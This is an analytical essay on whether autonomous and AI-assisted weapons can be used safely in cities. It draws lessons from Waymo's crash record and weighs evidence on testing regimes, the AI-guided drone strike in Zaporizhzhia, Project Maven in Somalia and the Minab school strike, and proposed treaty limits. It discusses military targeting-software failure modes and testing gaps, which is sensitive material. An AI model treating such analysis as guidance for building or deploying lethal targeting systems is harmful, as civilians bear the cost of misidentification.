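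The car had no sensor that covered the space underneath it, although its accelerometers had registered the collision. Cummings attributes the failure to computer vision having no memory. That explains this car's behaviour, but not every possible design lacks memory. Software that keeps estimating the probability of things its sensors can't detect, as in a POMDP, could have assigned a high probability to a person being under the car after she left the camera's view.

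Waymo's cars have run into poles, gates and flooded roads. Lidar can't measure the depth of water, and it can miss long, thin objects. A failure rate averaged over millions of miles can easily hide such a weakness. Suppose one mile in 10 million crosses a flooded street, and the car fails there every time. It would fail this way only about 27 times in Waymo's 271 million miles. In a bombed city with burst water mains, one mile in 100 might be flooded, and the same car would fail about once every 100 miles.

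In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in all its cars because the cars kept driving around stopped school buses. This is illegal in the United States because children may be crossing. Nobody was hurt. Cummings classes the fault as a planning mistake, meaning the car sensed the scene correctly but chose the wrong action. A weapon could fail in the same way if it recognised a bus but had no rule about the children who might be behind it.

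Waymo's cars have also had trouble with road works. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how the cars behave around construction sites, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Data*. Federal records listed no Waymo crash at such a site in Phoenix, so the company appears to have acted before anyone was hurt there.

Cummings's most common category, possible false detections, is more open to dispute. She places 50 per cent of California's driverless-car crashes in 2023 in this category, in which the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and the driver behind runs into it. The other categories are mistakes after someone else did something unexpected (33 per cent), missed detections (10 per cent) and planning mistakes (7 per cent). She finds the 50 per cent worrying because only about 30 per cent of crashes of human-driven cars involve a car struck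 from behind.

However, a high share of rear-end crashes doesn't imply a high rate. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were struck from behind 40 per cent less often per mile than cars driven by humans, and had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile overall. If human drivers had 100 crashes, 30 of them from behind, Waymo's cars would have 32 over the same distance, 18 of them from behind. The share would rise from 30 to 56 per cent even though there were fewer rear-end crashes. Some drivers also hit a car that braked for a real pedestrian. False detections do occur, but these crash counts are poor evidence of how often they happen.

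### What carries over to weapons

Waymo's record shows that software can handle at least some cities. A perception model can work in a crowded street if its developers have enough local experience and the car can respond safely when the model is unsure. The table compares those conditions with what a small attack drone might have.

| | Driverless taxi | Small attack drone over a city at war |
|---|---|---|
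| Map | Detailed, made in advance | Stored images, possibly older than the damage |
| Area | Streets the company has chosen | Wherever the targets are |
| Human help | Staff at a remote centre | None if jamming or buildings block the link |
| When in doubt | Slow down or stop | Circle, fly home or crash |
| Local experience | Up to 92 million miles in one area | Possibly none before the first attack |
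| Other people | Mostly want to avoid a crash | Some are trying to deceive it |

The map and the service area keep the taxi close to its training data. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that are already mapped. The company can refuse to enter a district until it is ready, and it can stop serving one when conditions change, as it did with freeways. An army can also keep its weapons out of a district, but this gives the enemy a reason to move there.

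Experience takes years to collect, but a force that enters an unfamiliar city may have only days to prepare. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. In Phoenix, its cars drove 74,000 miles without a driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. Its five areas get almost no snow, so even this record is not evidence of how the cars would perform in a city with snowy winters.

Cummings argues that no company operates a self-driving car, because all of them depend on remote staff who interpret scenes or steer. She therefore rejects any claim that AI drives better than people. Her argument doesn't undermine the crash rates, which cover the whole service, including its staff, but it does mean that nobody knows how well the cars would do alone. A remote helper probably can't prevent a collision half a second away, but can guide a stuck car past a fire engine, and a drone without a communications link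 wouldn't have that help.

A taxi also has an easier task than a weapon because it can treat everything solid as something to avoid. It stays safe even if it labels a folded crane "truck". A weapon has to hit one kind of object and spare the others, so the same wrong label could lead it to attack the crane. Better maps and more miles wouldn't change this difference, which accounts for some of the taxi's success.

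Driverless taxi companies find out about most of their mistakes. The cars record a crash on several sensors, and federal rules require the company to report it. It is harder to find out what a one-way drone hit, because the drone destroys its own camera and any witnesses may be on the other side of the front.

### Cummings's case for physical test ranges

Armed forces seldom publish how their systems fail, so Cummings treats driverless cars as the best available substitute. Her main lesson is that developers discovered the two most common kinds of failure, false detections and mistakes after unexpected actions, only once the cars were on real streets. While designing the cars, they had expected the two least common kinds, missed detections and poor planning. An army that tests its weapons only in simulation may therefore never find their most common faults.

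She wants governments to build physical test ranges, share the cost with companies, and agree on detailed test procedures with bodies such as NATO and the United Nations. Because weapons move too fast for people to supervise directly, she wants people to certify the software before use. She doesn't recommend banning AI in weapons, because the same software runs in household devices and aircraft. She also notes that airlines solved many early problems with automation in the 1990s by sharing accident reports, which driverless-car companies don't do.

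The argument for testing outside a simulator is sound, but the argument for test ranges is weaker, because the failures Cummings describes appeared in San Francisco, not on a closed track. A range has real dust, glare and vibration, but its builders choose what to put on it, much as a programmer does with a simulation. Her crash categories also come from California in 2023, before Waymo had driven most of its miles. Her separate case against generative AI in weapons relies partly on tests of GPT-4, which came out in 2023, so it may not apply to current models.

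### How armed forces test autonomous weapons

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires developers to verify a weapon's hardware and software and to test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, break off, or ask the operator. The directive does not specify a number of trials or a maximum failure rate. Which conditions are realistic depends on where the army expects to use the weapon, so testers who never considered a city could be satisfied with a good result in a desert.

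According to Hindustan Times, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need only an update, though officials still disagree about what "autonomous weapon" means. The definition affects testing because a weapon that falls outside it might not have to meet the directive's requirements.

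The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April. The new text describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always "in the loop" for critical operational decisions. If people moved from starting attacks to monitoring them, they would have less time to catch a wrong label, and the outcome would depend more on how well the army had tested the software.

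Public accounts of recent trials describe simple tasks. Ukraine's defence ministry ran one in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times. A drone had to find a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least half a kilometre away, lock on to it and strike it without steering from the pilot. This is a useful test of tracking. At 100 km/h, the drone has to hold its lock for about 18 seconds. But the reported requirement includes no civilian traffic, buildings or bystanders, so a drone could pass without having to tell the armoured vehicle from a delivery van.

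In a Swedish demonstration that came closer to full autonomy, a drone picked its own target and bombed it successfully (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*), but it relied on a map that a person had drawn. The map gave the drone some of what a taxi gets from its fixed service area. One success shows that the method can work, but almost nothing about how often it does. For a single trial with no failures, the exact formula puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent.

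The US Army plans to test its recogniser in the desert at Yuma. None of these three trials, as their organisers or reporters describe them, puts a weapon in a populated or cluttered place. One reason is that testers cannot safely fire practice rounds into an inhabited street.

A mock town like those armies build for infantry training would be an improvement. It is particularly good for testing partial observability, because the organisers decide who stands behind each wall and can check how often the drone wrongly treats a building as empty. That would be very hard in a real city. A mock town is much less useful for testing how the drone handles unfamiliar objects. If the town contains 50 vehicles and 40 actors, the drone will meet the same ones on its thousandth flight as on its first.

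Flights over a peaceful city could supply the missing variety. An unarmed drone would run the targeting software and record what the software would have attacked. If the drone saw 200 new vehicles an hour, it would take 1,500 hours to reach the 300,000 needed for the earlier false-alarm limit, and ten drones could share those hours. People would have to check only the alarms, because nearly all the vehicles would be civilian. Such flights would measure false alarms in ordinary traffic far better than a test range does, but they would not include rubble, smoke, fleeing families or an enemy who hides.

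Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, concludes that military AI is developing faster than the practices for testing it. The report, partly funded by several technology companies, recommends testing systems against battlefield conditions absent from their training data and assuming that radio links will be poor or missing. *AI and Autonomy in War*, an older study by the American research organisation CNA, had already listed the inability of existing test procedures to evaluate AI as a risk that armed forces tend to overlook.

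### Repeated assessment after deployment

If some faults appear only in use, an army can at least try to stop them from recurring. Kwik (2025) proposes a way to do this in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*. Experts would review a weapon before its adoption and again when new information about it emerged. Commanders would also learn from earlier missions, monitor current ones and change how they use the weapon when they discover a fault.

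Kwik illustrates the problem with a hypothetical drone. Its testers check that it doesn't react to the clothing people wear in a region, and it passes. During a month of operations, it kills several civilians because a traditional pattern, seen from one angle, triggers a false recognition. Several platoons report similar incidents. The first death may have been an unforeseeable accident, but the later ones could have been avoided if the first platoon's report had reached the others.

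Quickly stopping use of a weapon after a wrong strike could prevent many more. Suppose a fault causes a wrong strike once in 500 attacks. There is a 55 per cent chance that 300 trials would miss it. If the army makes 50 attacks a day, the fault will cause about nine wrong strikes in three months. If somebody recognises the first one and every unit stops using the weapon within two days, the expected number falls to just over one.

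That result depends on somebody recognising the first wrong strike. If units recognise only one in five wrong strikes, the first report will come, on average, with the fifth. The attacking army may not control the street it hit, and it may record a burned-out van as a destroyed military truck. Kwik's proposal assumes that users act in good faith and have already met their legal duties on testing and precautions. An army that would rather not know about its mistakes could follow every step of the proposal without discovering them.

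Waymo's recall over school buses is an example of the same approach in civilian life. The company found a fault in use and changed the software in every car. Nobody had been hurt, and the company could have taken the cars off the road for a week if necessary. A comparable fault in a weapon may be discovered only when it kills residents of the first district where it appears. Kwik therefore presents repeated assessment as an addition to testing beforehand, not a replacement for it.

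Corrections also weaken the earlier test results. After engineers retrain a recogniser to ignore a clothing pattern, its 300 clean trials apply only to the old version, and the new one may make mistakes that the old one didn't. Waymo has the same problem, since its 271 million miles cover several years of software changes. Repeating all 300 trials would take a month at ten flights a day, so an army that retrains overnight would have to rely mostly on recorded scenes. Those can confirm that the old fault has gone, but they don't include anything the enemy has changed since the recording.

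## The record of autonomous and AI-assisted weapons in populated areas

Armed forces seldom test these weapons among civilians, so evidence of how they behave in cities comes largely from combat. Few cases have enough public detail to examine. In Gaza, news reports described Israeli software that generates and ranks targets for human approval, but the Israeli army told the Guardian that one of the systems, Lavender, is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence. More is known about a drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, American strikes in Somalia, and a missile strike on a school in Iran. Software reportedly picked the final target in Zaporizhzhia, while people made the decision in Somalia and Iran.

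### The drone attack on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 about six small Russian drones flew into Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, without transmitting radio signals. They were fixed-wing Molniyas, which resemble model aeroplanes, and their operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line.

The New York Times published its investigation of the attack in August. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), Kramer reports that operators programmed the drone to fly to that station. Stored images of the terrain helped it stay on course. Near the station, the software chose the object to hit, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise.

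The drone struck the wall of an apartment building before it could reach the tanks and exploded near people sheltering there, according to Hindustan Times. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

Ukrainian air-defence commanders suspected that the drones were autonomous because they carried cameras and small computers but no antennas. A missing antenna proves little by itself, since a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need one either. The code is better evidence of target selection than the terrain images, which show only how the drone navigated. Ukrainian officials say that the code revealed which kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack, and that they could read it because the computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, had no encryption.

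It is less clear which drone that computer came from. Kramer cites officials who say it came from the drone used in the attack, but The Insider reports that investigators found the computers in the wreckage of other drones. Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news site, notes that the New York Times article shows no wreckage from the drone that killed the three people. Its reporters photographed the computers in two others. Investigators may therefore have inferred how the fatal drone worked from similar ones that failed to explode. That would be reasonable, but weaker evidence than the drone's own computer.

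Most of the account comes from Ukrainian officials, military commanders and experts, and Ukraine is a party to the war. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, which identifies the hardware but not the software on it. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The other news outlets retell the New York Times investigation, so they don't independently confirm it. The evidence that Russia was testing self-targeting drones in the city is fairly strong, but the evidence about what the software selected in the last seconds of this flight is much weaker.

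### Why the drone hit a wall

The Insider writes that the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building near the petrol station, which suggests it had trouble navigating among obstacles. A drone can recognise a tank correctly and still crash into a building if it flies straight at the tank. A stored overhead image also shows where a roof is but doesn't directly show its height.

Fixed-wing drones can't stop or turn sharply. Suppose this one flew at 100 km/h and could bank at 45°. Its turning radius would be about 79 metres, and it would need about 39 metres of forward flight to move 10 metres sideways. If a wall extended 10 metres across its path, the drone would have to detect the building's edge at least 1.4 seconds before impact to avoid it.

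A recognition error could have produced the same crash. If the software had labelled something on the building "propane tank", it would have steered the drone into the wall. The cause could also have been a gust of wind, a broken control surface or damage from air defences. Investigators would need a record of the drone's last few seconds to identify the cause, including its video, the labels it assigned and the steering commands. Navigation is the most plausible explanation, but it is not established because no such record is public.

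The deaths also didn't require any mistake by the recogniser. Local air-defence officials say Russia was aiming these drones at civilian objects, such as pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, as well as at military recruitment centres. Software that worked perfectly would still have hit a propane tank in an inhabited city. The strike is poor evidence about whether software can distinguish military objects from civilian ones, because the developers apparently trained this software to attack civilian objects.

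Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone as a tool "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". If he is right, its makers relied on synthetic data, and differences between simulated and real streets could have caused errors. But nobody has published how often these drones recognise their targets. Ukraine says that Russia has tested them in Zaporizhzhia since May but has not said how many were launched, so the rate of fatal crashes cannot be estimated.

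Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukraine is testing self-targeting drones too, in Russian-annexed Crimea. Meduza notes that there are no reports of deaths from those attacks. This is weak evidence that the Ukrainian software is safer, because the number of attacks is again unknown and Ukraine has little access to the places it hits.

### American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

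Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, published a study by Shabibi in November 2026 of the period when Project Maven's software arrived in Somalia. The Intercept published a version as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Maven reached the Baledogle airbase in December 2017, according to Manson's book. The study compares Airwars's records of alleged American strikes in the two years before that date and the two years after.

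Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a blog summary of The Intercept's article, gives the figures from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

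Civilian deaths more than tripled, but much of the increase matches the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is also uncertain. Roughly 9 of 64 strikes harmed civilians before Maven, and about 32 of 153 did afterwards. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four. The counts also depend on which deaths people report, and reporting could have improved or worsened between the two periods.

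Other changes make it even harder to isolate the software's effect. In 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, American forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened these rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Any of these could have raised the death toll without Maven.

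The surge in strikes also began before Maven arrived. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in 2017 after Trump's declaration, more than in the previous five years combined, SpaceWar reported. Most of the 2017 months after the declaration fall in the "before" half of the Airwars comparison, so that half includes strikes under both the old and new rules.

No one outside the military knows which strikes used Maven, because that information is classified. A better study would compare strikes with and without the software in the same months, under the same rules and in similar places. It would also need about 460 strikes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between 14 and 21 per cent, but Airwars recorded 217 altogether.

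The totals cover all of Somalia, so they can't isolate the effect of towns or cities either. They are also a poor test of how the models perform in unfamiliar surroundings, because the Maven team first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

The study is more useful for checking the claim that AI has already made strikes safer. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That leaves the company's claim without public support, though it does not prove that Maven made targeting worse.

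Civilian deaths could also rise even if strikes became more accurate. Maven is meant partly to find more targets and speed up attacks. If software reduced civilian deaths per strike by 20 per cent but the number of strikes doubled, total civilian deaths would rise by 60 per cent. Studies therefore need to report both the harm per strike and the number of strikes.

### A correct detection and a disputed strike

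In one of Shabibi's cases, software detected an object correctly and still contributed to civilian deaths. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The American military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

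Maven correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked. If Barakat's account is true, the fatal mistake was about who was inside, which the vehicle's appearance did not establish. A model with better recall would have found the same vehicle and could have led to the same attack.

The US military has occasionally disclosed that it used Maven in some strikes. After one set of attacks in Iraq, a senior technology official said the software had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from these attacks, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The admission doesn't show whether the software mislabelled anything.

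### What inquiries established about the school in Minab

The missile strike on the school in Minab, Iran, involved old records, as described earlier. The public evidence is strongest on the change in the building's use, weaker on how the mistake got through the targeting process, and weakest on the role of AI.

Commercial satellite images clearly show the change in the building's use. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran doesn't possess. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children.

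A UN fact-finding mission examined the strike under existing law and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission's report is not binding.

The claim that the target record was outdated is well sourced but not officially confirmed. Bloomberg based its account on more than two dozen current and former American officials, and those who described the Pentagon's inquiry spoke anonymously. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon publish its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In November, a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation, and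 Palantir's chief technology officer called Bloomberg's account inaccurate, according to Banner & Backbone's *Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter.

The officials say that the Maven Smart System was part of the targeting process. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays their claim that it helped staff do hours of work on target lists in minutes, but also reports that there is no evidence that Maven chose the school by itself. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault.

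Even if the officials' account is accurate, the mistake might have happened without Maven, because the target record was already wrong. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and no member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had reviewed the site. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that the Pentagon's flawed process for selecting targets is the main problem, whether or not it includes AI.

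The case therefore supports only a narrow point, that faster software can't make up for a wrong record and may leave people less time to notice one. It doesn't show a perception model failing in a city.

### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes than people

People make deadly mistakes in populated areas even without autonomous weapons. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, describe the 2015 American bombing of a hospital in Afghanistan, which killed 42 staff and patients, and a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, including an aid worker. An army could reasonably prefer an imperfect machine that made fewer of these mistakes.

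Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, is the best-known advocate of the view that machines could eventually do better than soldiers. A soldier who fears for his life has a reason to shoot before he is sure what he is looking at. A machine doesn't need to protect itself, so its designers can make it wait, even if that means losing the machine. It also can't get angry, seek revenge or tire. Arkin's claim is about what future machines might do, so errors by current ones don't refute it.

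Kramer reports a related argument that armed forces should one day be required to put AI in their weapons. An ordinary artillery shell lands wherever its path takes it, even if a school bus has just stopped there. A weapon with a camera could recognise the bus and turn away. Minab offers some support for the argument, since the playground had been visible in satellite images for years and a final check of the target's appearance might have raised a doubt. According to Zee News, Palantir has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the tools said they had already found some anomalies.

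A comparison between people and machines is fair only if both work in the same surroundings, but armies tend to give machines the easier jobs. In the invented example below, people and machines each make 1,000 attacks.

| | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in open country | 900, of which 9 hit the wrong target (1%) | 200, of which 4 hit the wrong target (2%) |
| Attacks in cities | 100, of which 15 hit the wrong target (15%) | 800, of which 64 hit the wrong target (8%) |
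| All attacks | 24 wrong (2.4%) | 68 wrong (6.8%) |

Overall, machines look almost three times as accurate as people, but in cities they make nearly twice as many mistakes per attack. If the army replaced its soldiers in cities because of the overall figures, it would hit more wrong targets. Waymo avoids much of this problem by comparing its taxis with human drivers in the same counties, but no army has published an equivalent comparison for its weapons.

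A fair comparison between people and machines also requires similar targets and similar time to decide, because people do better when they can make inquiries before an attack. It also matters which weapon the machine replaces. A drone that mislabels one vehicle in 20 could still kill fewer bystanders than an artillery barrage on the same street. But if the drone is cheap enough that the army makes attacks it would not otherwise have made, those attacks add to the harm.

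Researchers could safely do part of the comparison by showing soldiers and software the same recordings of a city, with the same time limit, and checking both sets of answers against the facts. York's figures for Maven included a simple comparison of this kind, and the soldiers identified more tanks than the software. But people watching a recording aren't in danger, so the test would leave out the fear that is central to Arkin's argument. Realistic exercises could add some stress and fatigue, but not the prospect of being killed.

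Fear and tiredness also explain only some human errors. The mistake in Minab reportedly came from poor records, a rushed schedule and missing staff. Arkin could still be right about soldiers under fire, but removing their emotions would not fix mistakes that an organisation made long before the attack.

### Rules about where such weapons may operate

The ICRC wants a binding treaty now, without waiting for this comparison. The treaty would limit autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

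The limit on situations of use, which bars these weapons where civilians or civilian objects are present, would protect bystanders even if the perception model didn't improve. It doesn't depend on proof that cities cause more errors, because the same error kills fewer civilians outside populated areas. It also avoids much of the problem of partial observability. An army that evacuated a district of 50,000 people and missed 2 per cent would leave 1,000 behind, many of them indoors. If the rule covered only civilians, a commander could mistake that district for an empty one. Because it also covers civilian objects, the homes there rule out using the weapons, whether or not anyone is inside.

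One drawback of this strictness is that the rule would forbid an autonomous weapon in a city even if tests there showed that it harmed fewer people than shells, which would remain legal. Supporters can answer that no such tests are public and that states could revise a treaty later. People who expect autonomous weapons to soon outperform the weapons they would replace are likely to find that answer less convincing.

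The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply, because predictability depends on the surroundings as well as the software. A recogniser with thousands of well-documented flights over the sea could be predictable there but not over a city where it has never flown. A sensible ban would therefore have to cover particular uses of a weapon, and testers would need evidence from the place where it would be used.

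Many governments resist binding rules. Banner & Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents, and reports that two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Türkiye also resisted. Opponents commonly argue that existing law suffices. It already forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, and requires precautions, whatever the weapon. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual says the rules on attacks "impose obligations on persons", so a commander can't pass responsibility to a machine.

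Zaporizhzhia and Minab partly support this argument. If the propane tanks were civilian objects, existing law already prohibited an attack on them, and the UN mission needed no new treaty to reach its finding on the school. Existing law is less helpful when a commander sincerely expects a weapon to work. Suppose a weapon passes every test on a range, then attacks a mobile crane in a city because its training set contained none. Lawyers would have to argue about whether the commander should have foreseen the mistake. Under the ICRC's rule, they would only have to ask whether the weapon was operating among civilians or civilian objects.

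A treaty on autonomous weapons would also fail to cover many uses of AI. Bot Mutiny notes that target-identification systems such as Maven fall outside the UN definition, which requires a single system to select and strike a target. The ICRC's limits would cover the drone in Zaporizhzhia, if the reports about it are correct, but not the strikes in Somalia or Iran, where people chose the targets.

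Enforcement is difficult even for the weapons a treaty would cover. Hindustan Times points out that a drone that chooses its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that locks on to a target chosen by a pilot. Inspectors would have to examine the software, which after an attack usually means recovering it from wreckage. Ukrainian investigators could read the code they found only because Russia had not encrypted it, which would be easy to do. Export controls help little because the main international agreements don't cover autonomy software for small drones, and the Jetson Orin is a consumer product that sells from $249.

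In November 2026, a Geneva conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons, gave government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews. Russian objections blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Banner & Backbone.
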